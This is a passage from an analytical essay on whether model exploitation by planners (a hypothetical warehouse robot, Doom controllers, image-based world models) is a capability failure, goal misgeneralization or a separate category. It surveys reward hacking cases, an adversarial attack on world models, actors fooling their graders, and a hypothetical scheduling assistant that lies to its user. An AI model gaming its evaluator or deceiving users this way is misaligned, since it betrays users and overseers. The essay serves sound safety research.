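Even a perfect model didn't remove the effect. On the RockSample benchmark, Jiang and colleagues let a tree-search planner sample from an accurate simulator, so its only limitation was the number of samples. An intermediate search depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased as the number of samples rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000.

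Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) named the problem in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They describe planner overfitting as optimizing an agent's behavior to exploit errors in its model, which is close to what later papers call model exploitation. They generalized the earlier result to any restricted set of policies. The loss is at most the true return given up by excluding better policies, plus twice the largest gap between predicted and true return for any policy in the set. As the set grows, the first part can only fall or stay the same, and the second can only rise or stay the same.

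Shortening the horizon is then one way of restricting the set. Arumugam and colleagues also tried planning as if some fraction of actions will be random, which makes it harder to tailor a policy to the model's errors. In random environments like those of Jiang and colleagues, an intermediate amount of randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data increased. The curves closely resembled those for shorter horizons, so the researchers suspected that the two methods have the same effect, since random actions make the distant future count for less.

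Arumugam and colleagues' last experiment limited the size of the policy itself. They used Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a target. They recorded 40,000 episodes of 200 steps, trained a small network to predict the dynamics, and then trained policies entirely inside that network. The policies had a single hidden layer of between 1 and 2,000 units, and the results were averaged over 40 runs. Larger policies scored higher in the learned model, but in Lunar Lander itself performance declined beyond about 250 units. The learned model was the same for every policy, so the larger policies did worse because they fit it better.

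None of these remedies would have helped the warehouse robot. With a shorter horizon, it would still rank the glass door above the corridor. Random actions don't help either, because the robot makes only one choice, and mixing the same amount of noise into each option leaves their order unchanged. The robot has one large error, about an action missing from its data, whereas the errors that Jiang and colleagues studied came from small samples and were scattered over the whole environment. When an action was missing from their data, they assigned it a middling reward of 0.5 and an equal chance of leading to each state, but a neural network has no such neutral default and may predict anything.

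*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method closer to what the robot needs. The method sets a separate planning horizon for each state according to how much model error accumulates around it, and learns those errors from experience. This made policy learning significantly more efficient, but an engineer would still need to collect some experience near the door.

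Both papers show that one can explain and reduce the failure without mentioning goals. Neither says that the planner has acquired a new goal, just as no one says that of an overfitted image classifier. This doesn't mean that experts have already classified the failure, or that it would be wrong to describe it in terms of goals. Both papers aimed to raise true returns, and they appeared before researchers had the term "goal misgeneralization".

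### The robot doesn't look incompetent

Ordinary incompetence in an unfamiliar situation looks different from the robot's behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent has learned to visit colored spheres in the right order. When the researchers flip its view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. The robot picks a destination and drives straight toward it. Its search works perfectly and its motors carry out the plan, so it can seem perverse to say that it lacks capability.

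The reply is that competence has to be measured in the world. Ngo and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires behavior that competently advances some goal in the new situation. The CoinRun agent meets this requirement because it reaches the end of the level. The robot plans for early delivery but never achieves it. It is like a driver who follows an old map onto a bridge that no longer exists. The driver may handle the car very well but lacks knowledge of the road.

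The Doom controllers trained at low temperatures support the same point. They did almost perfectly in the model but slightly worse than random play in the game, so anyone who saw only the game would have called them incompetent.

This reply depends on what counts as a capability. *Goal Misgeneralization* provisionally defines a system as capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well. The paper counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended task in this sense and its behavior fits some other goal. Tuning the robot on a few recordings of collisions might be enough to make it deliver well. By this definition, it would then have been capable of delivering all along, so the first condition wouldn't rule out goal misgeneralization, and the capability label would be less secure.

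### Are capability failures only accidents?

The label also affects how much people worry, because Langosco and colleagues expect capability failures to cause nothing worse than "accidents due to incompetence". Competent pursuit of a wrong goal can do more harm. In the colored-spheres example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent that follows a guide who visits the spheres in the wrong order collects a large negative reward, whereas doing nothing or moving at random would usually earn 0 or 1.

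The word "accident" suggests bad luck, but a planner's errors aren't a matter of luck. A robot that chose among its three actions at random would drive at the glass one time in three. The planner does it every time, and so would other robots with the same model and reward. In the earlier example of 300 equally good plans, one of the few unfamiliar plans almost always won, because search favors plans that the model overrates. So even if other capability failures are harmless because systems rarely stumble on their worst mistakes, this one isn't.

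Defenders of the label can accept all of this and still point out that the planner selects actions for predicted reward, not for harm. Suppose the model wrongly predicts early delivery for ten actions, nine of which would leave the robot stuck behind a pallet and one of which would wreck it. All ten have the same predicted return, so a planner that breaks ties at random will wreck the robot one time in ten. A planner with an accurate model and a reward that favored wrecks would choose the wrecking action every time. If someone blocked that action, it would look for another way to wreck the robot.

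I think this reply is right about the direction of the search, but it doesn't establish that the damage will be small.

The overrated plans may be more dangerous than average. A model whose data include no collisions may underestimate the risks of speed and force in general, so the plans that look fastest could also be the most destructive. None of the experiments above measured this, because they scored policies by lost reward, not damage. Langosco and colleagues' claim is plausible for systems that fail to do anything sensible, which is how they describe the capability failures in earlier work. But a planner with a bad model can fail by carrying out a long and effective sequence of actions, and the harm then depends on what those actions do in the real world.

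## The case for calling it a goal failure

The case for a goal failure starts from the fact that a planner optimizes the reward of predicted states, so a false prediction changes what it optimizes even if the reward contains no mistake. The warehouse robot's reward code seems to give the robot the right goal, since it ranks early delivery above late delivery and both above a wreck. But the code scores only the states that the world model predicts, and for the glass door the model predicts early delivery.

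### What the planner maximizes

For an action a, the world model predicts the outcome M(a), and the actual outcome is W(a). If R gives the return of an outcome, the planner picks the action with the highest R(M(a)), while the owner wants the action with the highest R(W(a)). The planner's effective objective is R(M(a)), which depends on the model as much as on the reward.

Suppose a second robot has a perfect world model but a bad reward, which gives 0.9 per step for lying broken beside the door and 0.6 for late delivery. It predicts the crash, yet it computes the same scores as the warehouse robot: 0 for the shelves, 5.4 for the corridor and 8.1 for the glass. The search uses only these scores, so both robots drive at the glass. If the second robot has a wrong goal, it is not obvious why the warehouse robot doesn't.

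A thermostat can be ambiguous in the same way. If its sensor reads five degrees low and someone sets the dial to 20, it heats the room to 25. Only the sensor is wrong, but anyone who watched just the room temperature would think the target was 25.

*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes how an attacker could use this dependence on predictions. The attacker alters the planner's input so that the model responds to each action a as if it were another action, f(a). The predicted value of a becomes the value that f(a) had before. Suppose the robot's model is accurate, with returns of 0, 5.4 and 0, and f swaps the corridor and the glass door. The door now scores 5.4 and the corridor 0, so the robot drives at the glass, even though the attacker never changed the reward. The paper describes systems under such an attack as optimizing "a misaligned objective". This is only the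 wording of a security paper, but it is natural because whoever controls the predictions controls where the robot goes. Tian and colleagues point out that the planner keeps the candidates with the lowest predicted cost, so errors can have the same effect without an attacker.

In planners that work from camera images, prediction and reward also share an encoder, which processes the goal image and produces the states that the model learns to predict. If the encoder gives nearly the same numbers to a picture of a delivered parcel and a picture of a wreck, the planner will score a wreck as a success. Because the faulty encoder serves both prediction and scoring, the failure can't be classified by which component is at fault.

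The component that scores states also doesn't always reveal what a system pursues. The CoinRun agents of Langosco and colleagues had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how valuable each state was. The researchers replaced the wall at the end of the level with one that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and passed through it all 114 times it got that far, so inferring the goal from the critic would have given the wrong answer. The parallel with planners is imperfect, because a trained actor chooses moves without using its critic, while a planner uses its reward to evaluate every candidate plan.

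### Agent or device

The effective-objective argument still needs a definition of goal failure that the robot meets. Langosco and colleagues give one based only on behavior. An agent undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in a changed environment because it "continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward". They use the term "behavioral objective" for the reward the agent appears to optimize.

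The formal version compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, which is a record of states and actions. Either the policy is an agent that pursues some reward R, or it is a device that follows some fixed rule d without aiming at anything. Since nobody knows which reward or rule to assume, each explanation averages over many of them, with prior weights η:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

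Under Definition 2.1, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the new environment and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average for the trajectories it produces there.

Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They modeled an agent as heading for one particular square, and a device as choosing each move by the type of square in front of it (empty, wall, start or goal). Both models allow for some random moves. The researchers scripted four kinds of behavior instead of training policies, used random starting points, and computed how well each model fit each behavior. A lower number in the middle columns means a better fit.

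| Scripted behavior | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Walks to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it happens on a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Walks to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The formula classifies the second behavior as goal misgeneralization and the third as a capability failure, as intended. The scripts were clear examples of each kind, so the check doesn't show how the formula would handle more ambiguous behavior. Langosco and colleagues also acknowledge that useful priors over objectives are hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

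The warehouse robot makes only one choice, which is too few for this test. Suppose an agent aims at one of the three real outcomes, a device always takes one of the three actions, and all possibilities have equal weight. If random moves are added as in the gridworld, the favored action has a probability of 2/3 and each of the others 1/6. The probability of driving at the glass is then (1/3)(2/3) + (2/3)(1/6) = 1/3 under both explanations. The definition requires p_agt to be the larger of the two, so the robot doesn't qualify.

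It does qualify in a fuller version of the story, where the robot starts from random places in the warehouse, steers around the shelving and ends up at the glass every time. Its paths then look like those of the scripted walker that went to the goal's old position, and that walker was classified as an agent under the formula by several million to one. The robot's true return is 0. By Definition 2.1 this is goal misgeneralization, and the behavioral objective is to reach the glass door.

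The objective an observer infers for the robot also depends on what the observer assumes the robot knows. One way to model an agent, which Langosco and colleagues mention, makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its reward. We can use this to compare two candidate goals, the real delivery reward and a reward that gives 0.9 per step only for lying broken. Driving at the glass favors the second candidate by about 220 to 1 if we use the true returns, but favors the delivery reward by about 2.8 to 1 if we use the returns that the robot's world model predicts. The world model predicts no wreck, so under a reward for lying broken all three actions have a predicted return of 0, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the glass. Its choice is evidence that it wanted to be broken only if we assume it knew the glass would break it.

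### Whether the robot counts as capable

*Goal Misgeneralization* uses a different definition, with three conditions that must all hold in the new situation:

1. The system's capabilities include those it needs for the intended goal.
2. Its behavior is not consistent with the intended goal.
3. Its behavior is consistent with some other goal.

Behavior is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. The paper doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally or to want to pursue it, so the correct reward in the robot's code doesn't rule out goal misgeneralization. The robot clearly meets the second condition, because it delivers nothing. It also meets the third, because it reaches the glass door by the fastest route.

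The same paper distinguishes the ideal objective that designers have in mind, the design objective that they use to build the system, and the revealed objective that best describes what happens. It classes a gap between the design objective and the revealed objective as goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. The robot's ideal and design objectives are both delivery, while its revealed objective is reaching the glass. This scheme supports the goal label more directly than anything else in the two papers.

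The first condition is harder to judge. Under the paper's provisional test, a system is capable of a task if it can be tuned to do it well quickly, compared with learning it from scratch. If tuning on ten recorded collisions would correct a model that took weeks of driving to train, the robot counts as capable of delivery, and its crash counts as goal misgeneralization.

But if the model is wrong about nearly everything beyond the shelves, and correcting it takes as much data as the original training did, the same drive into the same door becomes a capability failure. The errors that changed the label had no influence on the robot's choice.

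The test is also lenient. The agent in the colored-spheres task that got stuck when researchers turned its view upside down could presumably recover if someone turned the image back, so it may count as capable too. But its behavior fits no other goal, so it isn't a case of goal misgeneralization. The low-temperature Doom controllers are similar, since their poor scores in the real game don't suggest another task at which they excelled. So even on a generous reading, the goal label covers only cases of model exploitation in which the planner does something coherent.

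An appendix to *Goal Misgeneralization* applies the test to a system that resembles a planner. An assistant books flights for a user, Alice, by scoring each flight on its cost, stops and whether it flies at night, then choosing the one with the highest score. Alice's real weights are −1, −5 and −3. The assistant instead learns 1, −5 and 2, which explain her past choices equally well but make it prefer expensive night flights. For this assistant, tuning means changing the three weights directly. It is therefore capable of any choice that some set of weights would produce, but not of choices that depend on a feature it lacks.

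This version of the test doesn't require retraining the warehouse robot. If an engineer lowers the reward for early delivery from 0.9 to 0.5 per step, the robot's model is still wrong about glass, but the robot takes the corridor and delivers, so by this standard it was already capable of delivery.

However, the booking assistant has the wrong weights and reads every flight correctly, while the robot has the right reward and misreads an outcome. A closer parallel would be an assistant that has Alice's real weights but misreads the price of one non-stop daytime flight as 2 instead of 9. It would book that flight over a similar one that costs 4. Few people would conclude that it had come to prefer expensive flights.

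### A goal that arrives after training

Both definitions come from work on systems that learn their goals in training. The CoinRun agents earned the same training reward whether they pursued "move right" or "get the coin", and they learned the wrong goal. In the main examples of *Goal Misgeneralization*, the wrong goal also fits what the system did in training. But "reach the glass door" does not fit anything the robot did while photographing shelves. The robot also could not have learned the delivery goal wrongly, because engineers added that goal afterwards as code.

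The same paper does contain one example in which the goal comes from a prompt rather than from the training of the model's weights. The researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked the user for their values. When the researchers then gave Gopher the expression 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. They still count this as goal misgeneralization.

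This precedent only partly supports the case. Gopher's ten examples fit two goals equally well, "ask for each unknown" and "always ask something". The robot's goal is not ambiguous in this way, because its reward function assigns a value to each outcome.

The best reply is that the robot's recordings fit two world models equally well, one in which the glass breaks the robot and one in which the robot gets through. Once engineers attach the delivery reward, a robot with the first model heads for the corridor and a robot with the second heads for the glass. By selecting one of these models, training determined which destination the robot would pursue under a reward that nobody had yet written. On this view, the robot acquired part of its goal in training.

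The reply matches the paper's general account of misgeneralization, in which two versions of a network do equally well on the training data but behave differently later. Conversely, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* remarks that one can view the failures Langosco and colleagues studied as exploitation of a model, formed in training, of the situations the agent will later meet.

The reply also supplies a goal that fits both the old job and the new one: "take the action with the highest predicted return under the current reward". While the robot photographed shelves, this goal was indistinguishable from the intended one, which was to take the action with the highest true return. But the description fits any planner whose search works, whatever it does. *Goal Misgeneralization* looks for examples in which the system does nearly optimally on some non-trivial task, and maximizing one's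 own predictions hardly qualifies. If it did, every planning error caused by a bad model would be a goal failure, and the label would no longer distinguish one kind of error from another.

One of the paper's hypothetical cases shows what the label usually means. An assistant that learned to schedule a user's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic keeps booking restaurants during it, although it knows she would prefer a video call. When she objects, it falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Better information doesn't help, because the assistant uses it to get her to the restaurant. The warehouse robot, by contrast, would change course as soon as its model predicted the crash.

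### Rewriting a false prediction as a wrong reward

There is also a mathematical argument for the goal label. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that one can always redescribe a case like the robot's as reward hacking with a different reward. The robot isn't an ordinary reward hacker, because it scores 0 on its stated reward when it carries out its plan, and an ordinary reward hacker would score well.

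The paper calls two reward functions hackable if, in the same environment, they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This mirrors its definition of exploitable transition models, with rewards in place of transitions. By Proposition 3, if the true and modeled transitions are exploitable for a task with reward R, there is a substitute reward R′ such that R and R′ are hackable in the true environment.

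The proof constructs R′ in three steps:

1. Take a pair of policies that the model ranks wrongly. Let π be the one that is really better, and π′ the one that the model prefers.
2. For each policy, count how often it takes each action in each state of the true environment, discounting later visits. Call these counts F(π) and F(π′).
3. Set R′ = F(π′) − F(π).

A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. So under R′, the return of π′ exceeds that of π by the sum of the squared differences between their counts. That sum is positive because two policies with different true returns can't have identical counts.

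For the robot, π takes the corridor and π′ drives at the glass. Each policy makes its choice once, at the start, and then stays in the resulting state for a discounted total of 9 visits. The substitute reward therefore gives +1 for driving at the glass and +9 per step for lying broken, and −1 for taking the corridor and −9 per step for late delivery. Driving at the glass has a total discounted reward of 1 × 1 + 9 × 9 = 82, and taking the corridor has a total of −82.

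| Action | Predicted return under the delivery reward | True return under the delivery reward | True return under the substitute reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph shelves | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take the corridor | 5.4 | 5.4 | −82 |
| Drive at the glass door | 8.1 | 0 | 82 |

A robot that understood glass perfectly and maximized the substitute reward would make the same choice as the real robot. But the substitute reward doesn't describe the real robot's other preferences. If the owner bricked up the glass door, the real robot would take the corridor, while the robot with the substitute reward would photograph shelves because it would lose 82 by delivering late.

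A better substitute gives a reward of 0.9 per step for lying broken, 0.6 for late delivery and nothing for photographs. It reproduces all three predicted returns, and it also leads the robot to the corridor when the door is bricked up. But suppose the warehouse has a ramp from which the robot would fall and break, and the model predicts this correctly. This substitute assigns the ramp a value of 8.1, while the real robot assigns it 0 and would not choose it over the corridor. One could revise the substitute again so that it rewards lying broken only at the glass door, and add further exceptions as new cases turn up.

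The proposition establishes only that some substitute reward reverses the order of two policies. It applies to every inversion, however small, and equally to a human driver with an outdated map. Because such a reward exists for any mistake of this type, its existence is no evidence that a particular planner has it as a goal.

Such substitutes are easy to find partly because rewards are flexible. A reward function can assign any number to any state and action, while transition probabilities can't be negative and have to add up to 1. The paper's Counterexample 1 shows that the translation doesn't always work in reverse. Suppose R gives 1 each time the robot flashes its lights, and R′ gives 1 each time it sounds its horn. With a discount factor of 0.9, always flashing the lights has a return of 10 under R and 0 under R′, and always sounding the horn has a return of 0 under R and 10 under R′,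 so the two rewards are hackable. But no false world model could make the horn look better under R, because R rewards the action itself, whatever happens next. A wrong reward can therefore cause reversals that no false prediction can.

### Sorting failures by their repair

*AI Finds A Way*, a collection of reward hacking examples, divides them into those with a flawed reward and those with a flawed training environment. It calls the boundary between the two "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the constraints of the environment jointly specify the task.

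In practice, the survey sometimes sorts cases by how the researchers fixed them. Agents learning to fight battles in the game StarCraft II left the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, which earned the agents a high reward. The researchers changed the rules at the boundary to stop the takeover, so the survey lists the cause as a flawed environment. It adds that if the researchers had penalized the agents for the takeover instead, it would have listed a flawed reward.

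In another case, agents playing hide-and-seek on an unbounded field picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the field and added a penalty for leaving it. The survey says this example could easily have gone in either group.

The survey places the Doom controller among the flawed environments, where the stated objective may be perfectly accurate. People who call this a goal failure can point out that the survey still lists it under reward hacking. But that heading covers both groups, so it doesn't imply that the controller had a wrong goal.

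If we classify failures by how they can be repaired, the warehouse robot's failure could be a goal failure or a capability failure. Engineers can make the robot take the corridor by correcting the world model or by lowering the reward for early delivery to 0.5 per step. The two repairs have different results when the warehouse has an open gate that actually allows early delivery. With the corrected model and the original reward, the robot values the gate at 8.1 and uses it. With the lower reward, it values the gate at 4.5 and still takes the corridor, so every delivery is late.

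## The case for a separate category

An engineer could also prevent the warehouse robot's crash without changing the world model or the reward, by restricting the planner to actions that appear in the robot's recordings. These include the shelves, with a predicted return of 0, and the corridor, with a predicted return of 5.4, so the robot would take the corridor and deliver late. The world model would still make the false prediction about the glass, but the planner would no longer use it.

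The argument for a separate category starts from this third repair. The crash required a false prediction, a high reward for the predicted outcome, and a search over every action. The predictor, the reward and the search might each pass a test on their own. On this view, the fault lies in searching hard over an imperfect predictor, which a scheme with only "capability" and "goal" categories does not cover.

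The amount of search can by itself determine whether a planner exploits errors in its model. In the earlier example of 300 equally good plans, a planner that chose at random would rarely pick an unfamiliar plan, but one that used the same model and reward to choose the highest-scoring plan would almost always pick an unfamiliar one.

But almost any failure has several necessary conditions, so this argument is not enough on its own. Supporters of the category also need a way to tell which failures belong in it. Jia and colleagues, who set out to explain why image-based planners fail, offer the most detailed one.

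### Search failures and scoring failures

Jia and colleagues call it a search failure when a planner never tries a good plan that its own cost function would have preferred, and a scoring failure when the cost function ranks a bad plan first. You can't tell from the planner's records which one happened, because they contain only the plans it tried.

To find out, the researchers use tasks with a known solution. They take 30 steps from a demonstration, execute those actions in the simulator, and make the final picture the goal. The demonstrated actions therefore solve the task. When the planner fails, the researchers compute what its own cost would have been for those actions. Let c(a) be the predicted cost of a plan a, C the set of plans that the search evaluated, and ā the known solution. The failure is a search failure if

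c(ā) < min c(a) over all a in C

and a scoring failure otherwise. Researchers in machine translation had used a similar probe, checking how a model scores the reference translation.

In one PushT task, the known solution had a predicted cost of 0.091, while the best of 900 recorded candidates had a cost of 0.33, so the planner would have selected the known solution if the search had found it.

A second measurement shows whether prediction errors caused a scoring failure. The researchers execute a plan, encode the resulting picture, and compute its distance to the goal picture. They call this distance the real-outcome cost. As in the comparison by Tian and colleagues, any gap between the real-outcome cost and the predicted cost comes from the world model.

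### What the probe found

CEM failed on 20 of 64 PushT tasks. The researchers executed 900 of the 9,000 candidates from each search, and only three of the 20 failed searches had a successful candidate among those executed. In the other 17, the model scored the known solution better than every recorded candidate.

They then repeated the probe on new PushT episodes and in three other simulated environments. In Wall, an agent must go through a door. In Metaworld, a robot arm manipulates objects, and RoboCasa simulates a kitchen. JEPA-WM is a second image-based world model, and V-JEPA-2-AC is the robot-arm model from *V-JEPA 2*.

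| Environment | World model | Failures | Search failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, development tasks | DINO-WM | 20 | 17 |
| PushT, new episodes | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT, new episodes | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

The Metaworld result is the clearest case of prediction errors leading a planner to choose a bad plan. DINO-WM predicted a cost of 0.58 for the known solutions, whose real-outcome cost was 0, and a cost of 0.32 for the plans CEM chose. In all 68 tasks where CEM's lowest-cost plan failed, the plan's real-outcome cost was higher than predicted, by a median factor of 2.3.

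Jia and colleagues use the AUROC to measure how well the cost separates successful plans from failed ones. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.94 when the cost was computed on real outcomes and 0.54 when it was computed on predicted ones. Among plans for the same task, the success had the lower cost in 98% of success-failure pairs on real outcomes but in 25% on predicted ones, which is below the 50% expected by chance. Selection may explain this, because CEM chose the failed plans for their unusually low predicted costs.

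These figures also help show whether prediction or scoring failed when the two share an encoder. The same encoder and distance worked well on real images from Metaworld, so the error there came from the predictions.

### When prediction errors start to matter

A simple error model explains why one planner fails by search and another by scoring. Jia and colleagues write the predicted cost as the real-outcome cost plus an error:

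c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a)

Suppose that the known solution has a real cost of 0 and every candidate has a real cost of at least Δ. The predicted cost of the known solution is then just its error, ε(ā), while the cheapest candidate has a predicted cost of at least Δ plus the smallest error among the candidates. A scoring failure therefore requires

ε(ā) − min ε(a) ≥ Δ

In other words, the errors have to be at least as large as the real gap between the good plan and the bad ones. If they average zero and their tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a failure is a search failure with probability at least 1 − δ once

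Δ ≥ σ√(8 ln(2(|C| + 1)/δ))

The gap has to be about 10σ for 9,000 candidates and 95% confidence. The proof assumes a fixed set of candidates, but CEM uses earlier scores to choose later candidates, so the researchers treat the formula as a prediction to test.

One test kept the PushT tasks and the search the same and made only the model worse, by rounding the predictor's numbers to fewer bits (quantization). The researchers then compared two ways of using stored demonstrations that start and end like the current task. A warm start puts 100 of them among CEM's first 300 samples. Averaging takes the mean of the 30 most similar and executes it without using the model, so quantization doesn't affect it. Averaging solved 53 of 96 new episodes.

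| Predictor | DINO-WM: scoring failures as a share of failures | DINO-WM: warm start, solved of 96 | JEPA-WM: scoring failures as a share of failures | JEPA-WM: warm start, solved of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 22% | 86 | 33% | 85 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 0% | 85 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 38% | 86 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 73% | 67 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The shares come from only 32 development tasks per model and level, so the small ones are rough, but the pattern is clear at the extremes. As the predictions get worse, scoring failures replace search failures, and eventually it is better to ignore the model. The type of failure on PushT therefore depends on prediction quality.

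Another test gave CEM four times as many samples per round. The researchers predicted beforehand that improvements in predicted cost would correlate with improvements in real-outcome cost on PushT but not on Metaworld. The rank correlations for the two models were 0.51 and 0.24 on PushT, and −0.10 and −0.02 on Metaworld. With DINO-WM, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks, but the number of tasks solved fell from 45 to 43. On PushT, the number solved rose from 62 to 70 of 96.

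The evidence from JEPA-WM is weaker. Its difference between the two environments could be due to chance, and so could the rise in its Metaworld successes from 27 to 34 with the larger search.

### Three faults, and which one is exploitation

A scoring failure can arise because the cost function scores real outcomes wrongly or because it receives false predictions. Separating these two causes gives three possible faults, in search, prediction and the cost function. Jia and colleagues mention that a 2026 workshop paper by Haoran Li already divides planning losses into prediction, metric and search.

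Three versions of the warehouse robot illustrate the scheme. The first has an accurate model and the right reward, but its search samples only the shelves. The second is the original robot. The third, from the previous section, predicts the crash correctly but has a reward of 0.9 per step for lying broken. The known solution in each case is the corridor. The table applies each robot's own reward to the predicted outcome and then to the real one.

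| Fault | Robot's choice | Choice, predicted | Corridor, predicted | Choice, real | Corridor, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Shelves | 0 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Prediction | Glass door | 8.1 | 5.4 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Cost | Glass door | 8.1 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 5.4 |

If the robot chose the glass door even though its reward function scores the corridor's predicted outcome higher, the search is at fault. If the reward function scores the corridor higher only on the real outcomes, the prediction is at fault. If it scores the glass door higher even on the real outcomes, the reward function itself is wrong.

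The last comparison, between the known solution and the planner's choice, cannot reveal a fault in the cost in the PushT and Metaworld tests. The goal in these tests is the final picture of the known solution, so that solution's real-outcome cost is 0 by construction and no plan can have a lower one. The AUROC of 0.94 is better evidence that the cost was sound, because the researchers computed it without the known solutions.

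Metaworld's official test probably does contain a cost fault. It puts the goal 100 steps away, farther than any plan the planner can consider would reach. So even if every prediction is correct, distance to the final picture is a poor guide to which plan makes the best start.

Model exploitation is only one kind of prediction fault. Suppose the robot's model is right about the shelves and the glass door but wrongly predicts that the corridor is blocked. The robot photographs shelves and earns 0, as predicted. Its model has underrated the good plan without overrating the chosen one, so this is not exploitation. An engineer who looks for plans that do worse than predicted would catch the crash at the glass door but miss this failure. On Metaworld, the model both underrated the known solutions and overrated the plans that CEM chose.

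### Impossible targets

Some planners use a generative model to propose a state to aim for, called a target, and then look for a way to reach it. The model can propose targets that the agent can't reach. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) finds that most such agents blindly trust the targets they generate. Zhao calls the resulting behavior delusional planning and describes it as a common failure and a safety risk. If the warehouse robot worked this way, it might aim for a spot just beyond the unbroken glass door.

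Zhao distinguishes targets that are permanently infeasible from those that are only temporarily so. The remedy is to add a learned evaluator that estimates whether targets are feasible, so that the agent can reject infeasible ones. This design follows an account of human delusions in which one system forms beliefs and another checks them. Adding the evaluator significantly improved performance in several kinds of planning agents.

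This gives the separate category some support, because the generator can still make mistakes but the repair stops the planner from acting on them. But better performance alone doesn't show whether the evaluator prevented capability failures, goal failures, or both. Knowing which states one can reach is also knowledge about the world, so an advocate of the capability label could say that Zhao supplied a missing capability. The evaluator is also a learned predictor, and a hard enough search might exploit its errors too.

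### Planners that look for flaws in their evaluators

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, presents that last worry as an objection to a whole class of agent designs. These agents have an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them, and the actor optimizes mainly or only for the grader's score. Such an actor has a reason to look for adversarial inputs, meaning plans that get a high score by exploiting the grader's errors.

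His example is a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard. At first, he would behave the same way in either case. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and a son who cares about her evaluations learns that plans that keep him near the teacher get slightly better ratings. If he became clever enough, he might discover that drawing certain scribbles on a blackboard gets a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. A son who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such scribbles.

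TurnTrout says that the grader can be a function over plans inside the agent, as well as a person or a device that the actor can tamper with. Predicted return is such a function. When a commenter asks whether the problem is just misspecified goals leading to reward hacking, he replies that both are "orthogonal to what I'm pointing at". He attributes the problem to a design in which one part of the system tries to trick another. He concedes that a perfect grader would solve it in theory, but doesn't expect anyone to build one.

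TurnTrout's critics in the comments doubt that the design can be avoided. One points out that if planning helps make systems capable, people will have to find a way to get its benefits safely. TurnTrout answers that he isn't against planning. He says he usually considers at most three plans, and he thinks it misleading to call this maximizing over all possible plans. Another commenter replies that people who consider few plans still fall for scams and crazy ideologies, so a limited search can also turn up plans that fool the person evaluating them.

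Another objection, from one commenter, is that if the grader evaluates only plans in the agent's head, a plan's chance of fooling it seems unrelated to whether the plan involves dangerous actions. TurnTrout responds that open-ended tasks are harder to grade because more can happen and the number of plans grows exponentially. That explains why there would be more errors, but not why the plans that exploit them would be harmful.

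The commenters also suggest remedies. One would use many graders and prefer plans they agree on, but TurnTrout objects that the actor would still be trying to fool each of them. Another compares human planning to a generator of plausible plans, nudged by a check on whether a plan would work, and expects that maximizing the check without the generator would produce nonsense.

Results from Jia and colleagues fit the last suggestion. On Metaworld, they found that starting the search from demonstrations reached about the same predicted cost as ordinary CEM but raised DINO-WM's successes from 45 to 88 out of 112. They attribute the improvement to the search staying near the demonstrations, where a low predicted cost usually meant success.

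Their PushT results, however, count against a sweeping version of the adversarial-input argument. CEM only maximizes a score over plans, and it evaluates 9,000 of them, yet most of its failures there happened because it missed good plans that its evaluator would have scored higher than the ones it chose. The evaluator was usually reliable enough for a search of that strength. The argument concerns much stronger optimizers, about which these experiments provide no direct evidence. CEM also has no model of its evaluator's weaknesses, unlike the boy with the blackboard.

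### Does a new category predict anything?

A separate category is worth having if it helps predict a remedy or a risk that the other two don't. The best evidence for a remedy comes from an experiment by Jia and colleagues, who left CEM's search unchanged and added 100 demonstrations to its final candidates. On the new PushT episodes, this fixed 30 search failures across the two models but none of the ten scoring failures.

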